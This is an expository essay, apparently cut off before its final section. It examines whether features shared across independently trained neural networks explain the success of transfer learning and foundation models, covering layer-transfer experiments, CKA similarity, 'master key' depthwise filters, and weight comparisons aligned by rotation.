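# Whether Universal Learned Features Explain the Success of Transfer Learning and Foundation Models

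## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

Transfer learning uses a neural network trained on one task, the source task, as the starting point for another, the target task. For example, a biologist with a few hundred labeled photographs usually starts from a network already trained on a million other pictures, because this gives better results for less work than training a new one. Large language models rely on the same practice at a far greater scale. The reasons transfer learning works are less well understood than its effectiveness. One explanation is that networks trained on different data learn much the same internal features, so a network trained on the source task already has most of the features it needs for the target task.

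### Layers, features, representations and encodings

An image network is a chain of layers. Its input might be a photograph of a zebra, 224 pixels on each side with three color values per pixel, or about 150,000 numbers. Each unit in the first layer multiplies small patches of those numbers by its weights, adds up the products and passes the result to the next layer. Each later layer does the same with the output of the one before it, and the last layer gives one score per category. In a well-trained network, the score for "zebra" is highest. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them a little at a time to reduce the network's errors.

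A feature is a property of the input that produces a response in one unit or in a fixed mix of a layer's units, called a direction. In a photograph of a zebra, a first-layer unit may respond to an edge at a certain slant, a middle-layer unit to stripes, and a late-layer unit to horse-like animals. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues noted in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014) that networks trained on photographs nearly always learn edge detectors and color blobs in the first layer, whatever the task, and that researchers suspect a software bug when they see anything else.

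A network's representation of a zebra photograph at a given layer is the pattern of activity the photograph produces there, for instance a list of 512 numbers, and a different photograph produces a different list. The encoding is what the learned weights contain, so it stays the same whichever photograph goes in. Guth and Ménard (2024) stress this distinction in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* because they compare the weights of networks, while most earlier comparisons used representations.

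### From the source task to the target task

Pretraining is the training on the source task. The classic source is ImageNet, about 1.28 million photographs that people have sorted into 1,000 categories. Self-supervised pretraining makes its targets from the data instead of using human labels. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a language model that must guess the missing word in "I like ___ sprouts". Similarly, an image network can learn to fill in the stripes in a hidden patch of a zebra photograph. The same paper introduced the term "foundation model" for a model trained on broad data, generally with self-supervision at large scale, that people can adapt to many tasks.

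Suppose the target task is to sort 500 photographs of butterflies by species. One way to adapt the ImageNet network is a linear probe, which keeps the pretrained weights frozen and trains a linear classifier to identify the species from the activity at one layer. If the classifier does well, the frozen features contain the information it needs. Fine-tuning continues to train some or all of the pretrained weights on the butterfly photographs, usually under a new last layer. It often works better than a linear probe, but the result is harder to interpret because the training may change the pretrained features. The natural comparison for both methods is a network with the same architecture trained from random starting weights.

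### Three claims in one

Guth and Ménard compared the weights of image networks trained on different collections of photographs and found them similar over a range of layers. They write that this shared encoding explains "at a more fundamental level the success of transfer learning", as well as that of self-supervised learning and foundation models. They propose that designers might build a principled foundation model by aiming for the most universal encoding instead of the best performance. However, they measured similarity between weights and ran no transfer experiment, so the step from similar weights to successful transfer is an inference.

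The inference involves three claims. The existence claim is that there are universal features, meaning features that independently trained networks learn even when their starting weights and training data differ. The reuse claim is that transfer uses these features. For example, the butterfly classifier relies on edge and stripe detectors that came with the pretrained weights. The explanation claim is that such features account for most of the success of transfer. Universal features could exist without being reused, because fine-tuning could overwrite the stripe detector and build something else. Even if the classifier still uses the detector, most of the improvement over training from scratch may come from another source.

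To explain the success of foundation models, universal learned features would have to account for more than transfer learning. Bommasani and colleagues say that transfer learning makes these models possible, but that scale makes them powerful, meaning hardware, architecture and the amount of training data.

### Universal and transferable features

Yosinski and colleagues call a set of features general to the extent that a network for another task can use it, and they point out that this depends on how similar the two tasks are. This defines transferability, whereas universality concerns whether separate training runs learn the same feature. A feature can have either property without the other. Many networks learn a unit that responds to the contrast between red and green, but it gives the same response to every black-and-white picture, so it is useless for a target task made up of such pictures.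 One network in ten might learn a detector for the spacing of veins in a wing, which would be the least universal of these networks' features but possibly the most useful for a task involving butterflies.

There is some evidence that universality and usefulness also differ in practice. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) ran 22,248 photographs of objects through 162 vision models. They broke down each model's pattern of similarities between photographs into 50 dimensions and scored each dimension by how reliably it reappeared in the other models. A model's average score was unrelated to its ImageNet accuracy (a correlation of −0.04 across 101 models). Dimensions peculiar to a few models also contributed as much to a model's similarity pattern as widely shared ones did. However, the more universal half of the dimensions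 better predicted which of three objects people pick as the odd one out, with 42% correct, compared with 37% for the less universal half and 33% for guessing. None of these results tests transfer to a new task, but they are enough to rule out treating "universal" as a synonym for "useful".

Universality also partly works against the explanation claim. If every network trained on photographs learns edge detectors, then a network trained from scratch on the target photographs will learn them too, provided it gets enough data and time. Pretraining then saves data and computation but provides nothing the network couldn't learn without it. *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (He, Girshick and Dollár, 2018) found this pattern in object detection, the task of drawing boxes around the objects in a picture, using about 118,000 training photographs. After 180,000 training steps, the network pretrained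 on ImageNet scored 40.3 points of average precision, the standard measure for detection, and the one trained from scratch scored 36.8. After 540,000 steps, they scored 41.1 and 41.3 respectively. The network trained from scratch could still catch up when only a tenth of the photographs were used. In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018), fine-tuning and training from scratch reached similar accuracy on photographs of car and aircraft models, but fine-tuning got close to its best accuracy about 17 times faster.

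Saving a factor of 17 is a real success, since someone with 500 butterflies cannot simply collect 100,000 more. *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025), a mathematical treatment with small experiments, likewise finds that the benefit depends on the amount of data and on the similarity of source and target. But the pattern does not always hold. In *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared pretrained models of the brain's electrical activity with the same architectures trained from scratch, and the gains from pretraining became larger and more consistent as labeled data increased. Either pretraining on brain recordings supplies something that target training does not readily find, or even the largest labeled sets in the study are still small. Neither explanation fits the simple view that pretraining provides early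 what every network would learn anyway.

### Other reasons why pretraining might help

Pretrained weights differ from random ones in more than their features, most obviously in scale. If the starting weights are badly scaled, activations shrink toward zero or grow very large as they pass through the layers, and training is slow. Pretrained weights have a workable scale whatever features they detect. In work on medical scans, researchers have copied the mean and variance of the pretrained weights in each layer without copying any features.

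*Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks* (Yu and Guth, 2026) shows that transfer can occur without shared features. Guth is also a co-author of the original claim. Yu and Guth had a small network memorize arbitrary labels for images of random colored pixels, and then arbitrary labels for real photographs. Random pixels have no edges or stripes to learn, but pretraining on them still helped the network memorize the photographs sooner. For a while, each epoch (one pass through the data) of pretraining saved more than one epoch of training on the photographs. Part of the effect came from the last layer, whose weights had grown 14-fold, and it vanished when Yu and Guth scaled those weights back to their original size. They call weight scale "an important confounder" in transfer experiments. The effect in the earlier layers survived rescaling, so some structure in those weights mattered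 as well. The experiments measured only training speed in one small architecture, with no test on new images, and they do not show that transfer usually occurs without shared features.

Good scaling is only one way that pretraining can make optimization easier. Pretrained weights may simply lie in a region from which training proceeds quickly. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) cut the target images into blocks, as small as a single pixel, and shuffled them. This destroys shapes but keeps the pixel values. On photographs and clip art, the accuracy advantage of pretraining shrank as the blocks got smaller, as it should if features were responsible. The advantage in training speed remained, and they conclude that it does not depend on feature reuse.

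A network may also carry over general computing routines, such as copying an item from earlier in a sequence or matching a closing bracket to its opening one. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained language models on brackets and similar artificial sequences, which contain no words, and found that this improved later training on language and code. Such routines are hard to classify because they are learned and stored in the weights, but they are operations on the input rather than properties of it, and they don't require the source and target data to share any content.

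The last rival explanation is overlap with the pretraining data. If some of the 500 butterfly pictures, or near copies of them, were already in that data, a good result is weak evidence about features. The risk is greater when the pretraining pictures come from the web. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced the image-and-text model CLIP, checks for such duplicates and reports that 21.5% of the images in the worst-affected test set had a close match in the training data. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), researchers removed the training images most similar to a test set and retrained the model, and its accuracy on that test set fell. The drop does not establish memorization, since similar images also teach relevant features.

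### Measuring similarity with CKA

Comparing two networks unit by unit fails, because the stripe detector may be unit 7 in one and unit 300 in the other, or be spread over twenty units. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, get around this with centered kernel alignment, or CKA. It ignores what the individual units do and asks whether two layers arrange the same inputs in the same way. Run the same n photographs through both networks and write the activity into two tables, X and Y, with a row per photograph and a column per unit. Subtract from each column its mean. The linear form of CKA is then

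CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. An equivalent recipe is to list, for each network, how alike it makes every pair of photographs, and to take the cosine between the two lists.

Four photographs are enough to show how it behaves. The entries below are activities with the mean subtracted. Network D has two units, and the other networks have one each.

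| Network | Zebra on grass | Zebra on sand | Butterfly on grass | Butterfly on sand | CKA with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| B | −2 | −2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| D | 1, 1 | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | −1, −1 | 0.71 |

A and B both separate the animals, and the reversed sign and doubled size don't affect CKA. C separates the backgrounds and shares nothing with A. D separates both the animals and the backgrounds, so it partly matches A. Their CKA is 16 / (4 × √32), or about 0.71.

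Kornblith and colleagues tested CKA on ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights. When they used it to match layers in one network to those in another, they found the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for the best of the older measures they tried. They also found that networks trained on two different collections of small photographs had similar early layers and dissimilar late ones. However, the directions in which activity varies most dominate the score, so two layers can score high and still differ in many finer features. CKA also compares only representations, so a high score doesn't show whether a target task uses what the two networks share.

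### Four checks

Evidence for the whole claim has to pass four checks, and most experiments were designed with only one or two of them in mind.

The first requirement is that the networks be trained independently, since copies of one pretrained network can remain similar because they started from the same weights. When Neyshabur and colleagues fine-tuned two such copies on chest X-rays, the first layers had a CKA of 0.67, compared with 0.0016 for two networks trained from random starting weights. (The second score is far below what Kornblith and colleagues found in early layers, so scores from different networks and data are not easy to compare.) Two large models with different starting weights are still only partly independent if they were trained on much the same web pages.

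A similarity score needs a chance baseline. If we copy network A from the table above and assign its four activities to the photographs at random, two of the six possible arrangements score 1 and four score 0, so the average is one third even though the two sets of activities are unrelated. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the chance score for unrelated representations rises roughly with the number of units divided by the number of inputs, which inflates the scores of wide networks. They use this kind of shuffling to measure the chance score and correct for it. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), ordinary CKA rose when the researchers added noise or shuffled the pairing, while a corrected version did not. No correction is perfect, because Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove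 in *Centered Kernel Distance* that CKA has no unbiased estimator, meaning that no way of calculating it from a sample is right on average. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) also argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the shuffling procedure can erase real trends when a study reports only the best match among all pairs of layers. Untrained networks are a useful second baseline because they show how much similarity comes from the architecture alone.

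A control for the role of features starts training from weights that keep everything about the pretrained ones except what they detect. Jiang and colleagues shuffled the pretrained weights within each layer, which preserves their sizes but destroys their arrangement. Most of the gain from pretraining disappeared, so the weights' sizes did not account for most of it. If a gain survives this kind of control, it did not depend on the features.

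Finally, the evidence must include a measured difference between a pretrained model and the same architecture trained from scratch, because high accuracy after fine-tuning proves little if training from scratch does as well. In *EMG-FM-Bench* (2026), a comparison of models on recordings of muscle activity, pretraining added about 16 percentage points on average to two versions of one model, while several other architectures did worse with pretraining than without. It also matters whether the difference is in final accuracy or in training time, since a cause that fully explains faster training may explain none of the gain in accuracy.

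Suppose the butterfly network reaches 60% accuracy from scratch, 72% from shuffled pretrained weights and 80% from intact ones. Shuffling destroys the learned features, so 12 of the 20 points gained came without them, which leaves about 8 for feature reuse. This split is rough because well-scaled weights may help less once good features are in place. The 8 points also combine the effects of features every network learns and features specific to this one. Measuring how much universal features contribute would require another experiment that transfers the two kinds separately.

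## Moving layers and filters from one image network to another

Researchers can test whether one network can use another's features by copying part of a trained network into a new one, freezing the copied part and training the rest on a different task. Yosinski and colleagues did this layer by layer in 2014, and later studies, including some on medical scans, adopted their design.

### Cutting a network at layer n

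Yosinski and colleagues split ImageNet's 1,000 categories at random into two halves, A and B, each with 500 categories and about 645,000 photographs. They trained an eight-layer network on each half. A network trained this way classified 62.5% of the test photographs correctly, which serves as the baseline. For each n from 1 to 7, they then copied the first n layers of the network trained on A into a new network, froze them, gave the remaining layers random weights and trained those layers on B.

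If the new network falls short of the baseline at n = 5, A's features at layer 5 may be too specialized to A's categories, or cutting a network in two and freezing the lower part may itself do damage. To measure that damage, the researchers added a self-transfer control in which they copied the first five layers of network B, froze them and retrained the upper layers on B. These features come from the right task, so any loss in the control comes from the cut. Any further loss in the transfer from A comes from specialization. The researchers also tested a fine-tuned version of each network.

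With one or two frozen layers, both the transfer from A and the self-transfer matched the baseline. Freezing more layers hurt the self-transfer network, most of all with four or five frozen, but with six or seven it nearly matched the baseline again. Yosinski and colleagues attribute the dip to what they call fragile co-adaptation. During ordinary training, neighboring layers adjust to each other, so a unit in layer 5 may work only with the particular mix of signals from layer 4. If layer 5 restarts from random weights above a frozen layer 4, training does not find an equally good match. With six or seven layers frozen, only one or two have to be relearned, which is apparently easy.

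The transfer from A lost a little accuracy at layer 3 and more from layer 4 upward, ending about 8 percentage points below the baseline at layer 7. The control also lost accuracy up to layer 5, so broken co-adaptation explains most of the loss there. The control had nearly recovered at layers 6 and 7, so the main cause at those layers is specialized features.

A random split makes the two tasks fairly similar. ImageNet has 13 categories of cats, for example, and each half gets six or seven of them. For a harder test, the researchers separated 551 man-made categories from 449 natural ones, and the drop in accuracy at the last transferred layer grew from 8 points to 25. If self-transfer at layer 7 reduces accuracy as little here as it did with the random split, nearly all of the 25 points come from specialization.

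Even features from the distant task were better than random ones. Accuracy fell quickly when the first one or two layers kept their random starting weights, and it was close to chance when three or more did. The architecture alone therefore contributed little in this network, although Yosinski and colleagues warn that random weights might work better with other layer sizes or training settings.

Fine-tuning gave the result that surprised them most. Networks that started from A's layers and then trained on B for another 450,000 steps beat the baseline, by 1.6 points on average and by 2.1 points when at least five layers came from A. The fine-tuned self-transfer networks trained for just as long and stayed close to the baseline, so the gain came from the earlier training on A's photographs rather than from the extra training time.

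This is good evidence for the reuse claim, because the network reached full accuracy on top of two frozen layers that it could not overwrite. It is weaker evidence for the existence claim. A's second layer serves task B as well as B's own does, but the layers above it learn from scratch and could adapt to quite different features that are equally useful. On the explanation claim, the experiment showed a gain of about two points with 645,000 target photographs, but it cannot separate the contribution of features that every network learns from that of features peculiar to network A.

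### Deep filters that transfer without loss

Researchers usually concluded from these results that features become more specialized with depth. *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis* (Babaiee, Kiassari et al., 2024) disputes this. Its main experiments use networks with a different kind of convolution.

The input to a convolutional layer is a stack of channels, each of which is a grid of one unit's responses across the picture. An ordinary convolution slides a small filter of k × k weights over every input channel and adds up the results to produce one output channel. It has a separate filter for each pair of input and output channels, so the same weights both compare neighboring positions and combine channels. A depthwise separable convolution splits this work into two steps. The depthwise step slides one filter K over each channel X and keeps the results apart:

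Y_c = K_c ∗ X_c

The pointwise step looks at one position at a time and forms weighted sums across the channels:

Z_i = Σ_c W_ic · Y_c

In a photograph of a zebra, a depthwise filter might pick out vertical edges in one channel, and the pointwise weights might combine these with the output of other channels into a response to stripes. Only the depthwise filters combine information from different positions in the image, but they are a small part of the network. With k × k filters and C channels in and out, an ordinary convolution has k²C² weights and a separable one has k²C + C². For 7 × 7 filters and 768 channels, the ordinary convolution has 28.9 million weights and the separable one has about 627,000, of which only 6% are in the depthwise filters.

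Babaiee and colleagues repeated the test with man-made and natural categories on ConvNeXt Tiny, a modern network built with depthwise layers. They copied the depthwise filters from a network trained on man-made objects, froze them and trained everything else on the natural categories. Accuracy was 86.9% when they transferred the filters of every layer, the same as without any transfer. It was 86.2% when they shuffled the filters across layers, and 86.9% when they used only the filters of the first three layers and repeated them through the rest of the network. If the late filters had specialized in man-made objects, these transfers should have failed. Babaiee and colleagues propose that some sets of filters, which they call "master key" filters, are general for visual data, and that depthwise filters tend toward them whatever the dataset, task or architecture.

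They also froze whole layers in networks with ordinary convolutions, as Yosinski and colleagues had done in 2014. ResNet-50 kept 92.5% of its accuracy with all 49 of its convolutional layers transferred, while smaller ResNets kept much less and came close to the 2014 result. The steep loss in 2014 was therefore partly due to the small size of the network. In another experiment they froze the late layers of ResNet-18 and trained the early ones. By the 2014 reasoning, the result would mean that the early layers are the specialized ones, which is a good reason not to infer specialization from a loss of accuracy alone. But the reversed test is not equivalent to the original, because early layers that are free to learn can produce whatever signals the frozen late layers need.

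### Eight filters and their formulas

Others had already found that trained filters look alike. Gavrikov and Keuper (2022), in *CNN Filter DB*, collected more than 1.4 billion 3 × 3 filters from 647 published models and found that their shapes vary little with the task or the kind of image. The largest differences were in the first and last layers, which somewhat conflicts with the idea that first layers are the most universal. Trockman, Willmott and Kolter (2022), in *Understanding the Covariance Structure of Convolutional Filters*, drew depthwise filters at random from a distribution they specified with a formula. In some cases, networks that kept these filters frozen did better than networks that trained their filters from a standard random start.

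In *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of filters that could replace the learned ones in depthwise separable networks (DS-CNNs). They collected the 7 × 7 depthwise filters of published models and trained a small network to compress each filter's 49 weights into a single number between 0 and 1, then rebuild the filter from that number. They used this network to generate 50 candidate filters from evenly spaced numbers. In ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, they replaced each filter with its closest match of the form af + b, where f is a candidate and a and b are fitted numbers. They then discarded candidates one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal reduced accuracy the least. Accuracy stayed high until about ten candidates were left and fell sharply below eight. A finer search around the best ten also ended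 with eight.

Replacing all 6,624 filters of ConvNeXt V2 Tiny with versions of these eight, without retraining, lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 83.0% to 76.7%. In the largest ConvNeXt V2, which has 49,632 filters, accuracy fell from 86.3% to 82.8%. Using eight random filters instead reduced every ConvNeXt model to chance. In HorNet, a different architecture not used in the search, the same eight filters lowered accuracy from 82.3% to 76.0%. This is unusually direct evidence for the existence claim, because a replacement succeeds only if the original filters had roughly those shapes. But all of these models learned from ImageNet, so the evidence that the filters carry over to other data comes from the transfer experiments.

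Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025), in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, showed that one can write the filters down without looking at a network. They used scale-space theory, the mathematics of how a picture changes as it is blurred. The starting point is a Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighborhood. On a grid of pixels, the weight at a distance of n pixels in one direction is

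T(n; σ) = e^(−σ²) · I_n(σ²)

where σ sets the width of the blur and I_n is a standard function, the modified Bessel function. The two-dimensional weight T(m, n) is the product of a horizontal and a vertical one. The eight filters are then:

- the blur T itself
- two centered differences, such as (T(m+1, n) − T(m−1, n)) / 2, which respond to vertical or horizontal edges
- four one-sided differences, such as T(m+1, n) − T(m, n), one for each direction
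- a sharpening filter, which subtracts a multiple of the blur's second derivatives from the picture

In the best-fitting version, the widths are between about 0.5 and 1.1 pixels, so the operations are very local. The plain blur is the most common, replacing 4,176 of the 6,624 filters in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny.

Substituting the formulas without retraining gave an accuracy of only 65.7%. Training the rest of the network around them recovered most of the lost accuracy. ConvNeXt V2 Tiny reached 82.79% with all filters trained, 82.70% with the eight extracted filters frozen, and 82.55% with the eight formulas frozen. The filters' exact shapes evidently matter little as long as the other layers can adjust.

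These runs provide limited evidence about pretraining because all the other weights came from self-supervised pretraining, and Lindeberg and colleagues inspected a fully trained network to decide which of the eight filters each channel would get. *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters* reports the same 82.7% for a network it describes as trained from scratch. Either the pretraining added almost nothing once the filters were in place, or the two papers describe similar runs differently.

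### Spatial filters and channel mixing

In 2014, freezing layers lowered accuracy by up to 25 points, but a decade later, freezing the filters of every layer did not lower it at all. These findings are compatible because the researchers froze different things. In an ordinary convolution, the filters also mix channels, so a frozen layer can no longer change how it combines them. In ConvNeXt, separate pointwise layers mix the channels, and these layers, which contain most of the weights, continued to learn.

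Cazenavette, Julin and Lucey (2025), in *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing*, tested spatial filtering and channel mixing separately. They rebuilt ResNets with separable convolutions, left one part at its random starting weights and trained the other. Networks that learned only the channel mixing came close to fully trained ones, both on ImageNet and on small images, and the gap closed as the networks became wider. Networks that learned only the spatial filters did far worse. Spatial filtering is still necessary, because accuracy collapsed when the filters passed each pixel through unchanged. Accuracy also dropped sharply when every channel got the same nine random filters. The network needs a varied set of spatial filters, and random ones are varied enough.

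The reason is simple algebra. If several filters F₁, F₂, … act on the same channel X and the next layer adds up the results with weights w₁, w₂, …, then

Σ w_j (F_j ∗ X) = (Σ w_j F_j) ∗ X

so the layer behaves as if it had one new filter, Σ w_j F_j. A 3 × 3 filter has nine weights, and nine random filters are almost certain to be independent, so the right mixture of them yields any 3 × 3 filter whatever. In a depthwise layer each filter acts on a different channel, and the argument needs some redundancy among the channels. *Structured Initialization for Attention in Vision Transformers* (2024) gives the condition: for f × f filters, f² independent ones are enough if each occurs at least k times, where k is the number of independent signals among the input channels.

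Gavrikov and Keuper (2023), in *The Power of Linear Combinations*, measured how much accuracy standard networks lose on ImageNet when their spatial filters are random and frozen. Networks with a pointwise layer after their spatial filters lost between 3.2 and 8.2 points, while ResNet-18, which has no such layer, lost 35 points. They then added pointwise layers to a close relative of ResNet-18 and left its spatial filters random. Its accuracy rose from 37.9% to 61.3%, and with 64 times as many filters to mix it reached 72.5%, practically the same as the 72.6% of the ordinary trained network. The network that Yosinski and colleagues used also had no pointwise layers to recombine its filters, which probably explains much of the collapse they saw with random weights.

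Random filters become a worse substitute as filters get larger. Gavrikov and Keuper found that large trained filters concentrate their weight near the center, while random ones spread it evenly, and mixing the random filters does not correct this well. A good filter bank can therefore help more with ConvNeXt's 7 × 7 filters than with 3 × 3 filters. Guth and Ménard found the same few spatial patterns (eigenvectors) in the filters of differently trained VGG networks, and they likewise conclude that most learning takes place across channels.

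### What a ready-made filter bank explains about pretraining

If pretraining provided only eight filters that fit on half a page, one could get its benefits by typing in the formulas instead of training on a million photographs. On a large target dataset, even random filters often do nearly as well as these. The features with the best claim to be universal can be among the easiest to do without. *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?* (2022) shows that different ImageNet networks learn a highly consistent first layer, but in deeper VGG networks trained on small pictures, freezing the first layer instead of learning it made almost no difference to accuracy.

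The filters matter more on small datasets. The two papers on master key filters report the following accuracies for ConvNeXt Femto, a small version of the network, on photographs of cat and dog breeds and of flowers. The rows differ only in the depthwise filters. In every row, the network learned its channel mixing from the target photographs.

| Depthwise filters | Pets (3,680 training photographs) | Flowers (2,040 training photographs) |
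|---|---|---|
| Learned along with everything else | 36.3% | 66.0% |
| Frozen, from an earlier run on the same photographs | 52.4% | 69.1% |
| Frozen, from ImageNet | 56.0% | 73.2% |
| Frozen, from hand-drawn sketches | 63.9% | 71.4% |
| Frozen, the eight filters | 66.4% | 77.7% |

ImageNet filters improved the result on pets by about 20 points, but filters from an earlier run on the same pet photographs provided 16 of those points without any new data. Most of the gain therefore did not depend on anything that ImageNet contains and the pet photographs lack. It may come from letting the network learn its channel mixing on top of settled filters, instead of learning both at once from a few thousand pictures. The other rows in the table support this. Filters from sketches beat filters from ImageNet on pets, although ImageNet has 118 categories of dogs, and the eight filters, which are not specific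 to animals, did best.

In this setting, universal filters produce a large gain, 30 points on pets, mainly because the network has less to learn. The gain shrinks with more training data. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training pictures, the network with the eight filters scored 96.3%, slightly below the 96.9% of ordinary training. He and colleagues found something similar in object detection, where enough training from scratch made up for the lack of pretraining.

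The 30 points are not a share of the usual benefit of transfer learning, because fine-tuning an ImageNet network starts with its channel mixing as well as its filters, a case the table does not include. Frozen transfer also cannot show whether the mixing is general. When Babaiee and colleagues froze pointwise layers instead of depthwise ones, accuracy on photographs of food fell from 87.6% to 63.6%, even though the frozen layers came from a network trained on the same photographs. A loss of 24 points in this self-transfer control means that the test mostly measures broken co-adaptation. We have to compare the weights themselves to find out whether separately trained networks mix their channels in the same way.

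## Comparing the weights of networks trained on different image collections

Guth and Ménard compared the weights of VGG-11 networks trained on different image collections. VGG-11 is a plain image network with eight convolutional layers. Most of their work went into making the weights comparable.

### Why raw weights do not match

The first layers of two networks are easy to compare, because both receive the same pixels. From the second layer on, a layer's inputs are the units of the layer below, and the random starting weights influence which unit learns which feature. Suppose unit 1 in network 1 responds to stripes, with activity s, and unit 2 responds to grass, with activity g. A unit in the next layer that detects stripes without grass could have the weights (1, −1), which give s − g. If network 2 has the same two units in the opposite order, its version of this detector has the weights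 (−1, 1). The two detectors respond identically to every photograph, although their weights have opposite signs.

Reordering the units would solve this problem, but network 2 may also divide the information between its units differently. One unit could respond with (s + g)/√2 and the other with (s − g)/√2. The detector's weights would then be (0, 1.41), which a rotation can turn into (1, −1) but reordering cannot.

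Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023), in *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, explain why rotations should be enough to align representations from different training runs. In their "rainbow" model, each layer's units are drawn at random from a distribution shared by all runs. By the law of large numbers, the dot product between a wide layer's representations of any two photographs is then nearly the same in every run, even though no unit in one run matches a unit in another. Two sets of representations with the same dot products can differ only by a rotation or a reflection. The researchers prove that, in networks that fit the model, the error left after the best rotation shrinks toward zero as the layers get wider.

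### Freezing the spatial filters

An ordinary convolution combines spatial filtering with channel mixing, so Guth and Ménard looked at the spatial part first. They treated each k × k filter as a list of k² weights and computed the covariance matrix of these lists, a table of which positions tend to have large weights together. The eigenvectors of this matrix are the basic patterns along which the filters vary, and each eigenvalue measures how much they vary along its pattern.

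In a network with 7 × 7 filters trained on ImageNet, the same few patterns ranked highest in every layer except the first, though they were slightly larger in the deeper layers. Networks with 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 filters learned recognizably the same patterns, and so did networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 categories) and ImageNet, all at 32 × 32 pixels. The layers differed mainly in their eigenvalues, which measure how much a layer uses each pattern. Even a network trained on ImageNet photographs with random labels learned the patterns, slightly distorted.

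Since the spatial patterns hardly varied, Guth and Ménard could fix them and study the channel mixing alone. They rebuilt VGG-11 so that each layer applies ten frozen filters to every channel: the five leading patterns and their negatives. (Babaiee and colleagues later needed only eight frozen filters.) A learned pointwise layer then mixes the results, and the rebuilt network recovers most of the original's accuracy. Its only learned weights are in the mixing matrices and the final classifier. Each mixing matrix W has n rows, one per output channel, and d columns, where d is ten times the number of input channels.

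### Rotating one network onto another

To find the rotation, one feeds the same photographs to both networks and records the activity that enters the layer in question, φ(x) in the first network and φ′(x) in the second. The best rotation A is the one that minimizes the average of

‖Aφ(x) − φ′(x)‖², subject to AᵀA = I

This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has an exact solution. Let M be the average of φ′(x)φ(x)ᵀ over the photographs, with singular value decomposition M = USVᵀ. Then A = UVᵀ. Because A must be orthogonal, it cannot stretch the activity, so the fit cannot create agreement by amplifying a weak signal that the networks happen to share.

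A unit with weights w in the first network then corresponds to a unit with weights Aw in the second. In the example above, A turns (1, −1) into (0, 1.41). The fit uses only the activity entering the layer, not the layer's own weights, so any agreement between the weights is a separate finding. For two networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights, the second-layer eigenvectors matched only after this rotation.

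The method depends on the two representations being rotations of each other. Guth and colleagues found that in most layers of ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, the error after rotation fell as the networks got wider, but in the last few layers it was still about as large as the signal. If two networks have dissimilar weights in a deep layer, they may have learned different things, or the rotation may have failed to align their representations.

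### Comparing populations of units

The rainbow model does not predict that individual units will match, so Guth and Ménard compared the whole population of units in a layer through its weight covariance:

C = WᵀW / n

In the first network's coordinates, the second network's covariance C′ becomes AᵀC′A. The leading eigenvectors of the first network's covariance C are the directions in the incoming activity to which the layer's units are collectively most sensitive. If these directions recur across networks, they count as universal features.

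Guth and colleagues tested how much of what a network has learned is in the covariances of its weights. They trained a network with fixed spatial filters on CIFAR-10, recorded the covariance of each layer's weights, and replaced the weights with random draws from Gaussian distributions with those covariances, rotating each layer to fit the one below. At the largest width, the trained network was 92% accurate. The randomly drawn network reached 85%, or 89% after they retrained its final classifier. Most comparable methods without learned features stay below 83%. In a smaller network, about 30 of the 128 directions in a layer accounted for nearly all of the accuracy.

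The same test failed on ImageNet at the widths people use in practice. Guth and colleagues suggest that describing the weights of such networks takes a more complicated distribution than a single Gaussian, and point to findings that some individual units in ImageNet networks specialize in recognizable things. Comparing covariances would miss part of what those units contribute.

### Separating learned directions from noise

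A layer has a limited number of units, and its weights start out random, so even an untrained layer has some eigenvalues that are much larger than others. Guth and Ménard therefore shrink the eigenvalues before comparing them. They scale the weights so that the random starting weights have a variance of 1, define γ = d/n, the number of inputs per output, and replace each eigenvalue λ with

(λ − 1 − γ)/2 + √( ((λ + 1 − γ)/2)² − λ ) if λ > (1 + √γ)², and 0 otherwise.

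The rule comes from Donoho, Gavish and Johnstone (2013), in *Optimal Shrinkage of Eigenvalues in the Spiked Covariance Model*. Suppose a layer has as many inputs as outputs, so γ = 1. Every direction in a purely random layer has a true variance of 1, but the observed eigenvalues spread out between 0 and 4. The threshold (1 + √1)² is therefore 4, and an observed eigenvalue of 3 is no sign of learning. An observed eigenvalue of 6 is above the threshold and shrinks to

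(6 − 1 − 1)/2 + √( ((6 + 1 − 1)/2)² − 6 ) = 2 + √3 ≈ 3.73

The true variance in that direction is about 4.73, but sampling noise inflated the measured value to 6. The variance was 1 before training, so training added about 3.73.

In the rebuilt VGG, the ten filters multiply the number of inputs by ten, so a layer with equal numbers of input and output channels has γ = 10 and a threshold of about 17.3. The comparison excludes weakly learned directions, which fall below this threshold, whether or not the networks share them.

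Donoho and colleagues show that the best shrinkage rule also depends on how one measures error. For an observed eigenvalue of 6, the best rules for four common measures give values from 1.37 to 3.73 after subtracting the starting variance. Guth and Ménard chose the rule that shrinks the least. This choice changes how much each eigenvector counts in the similarity score, but the eigenvectors stay the same.

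### A score with two reference points

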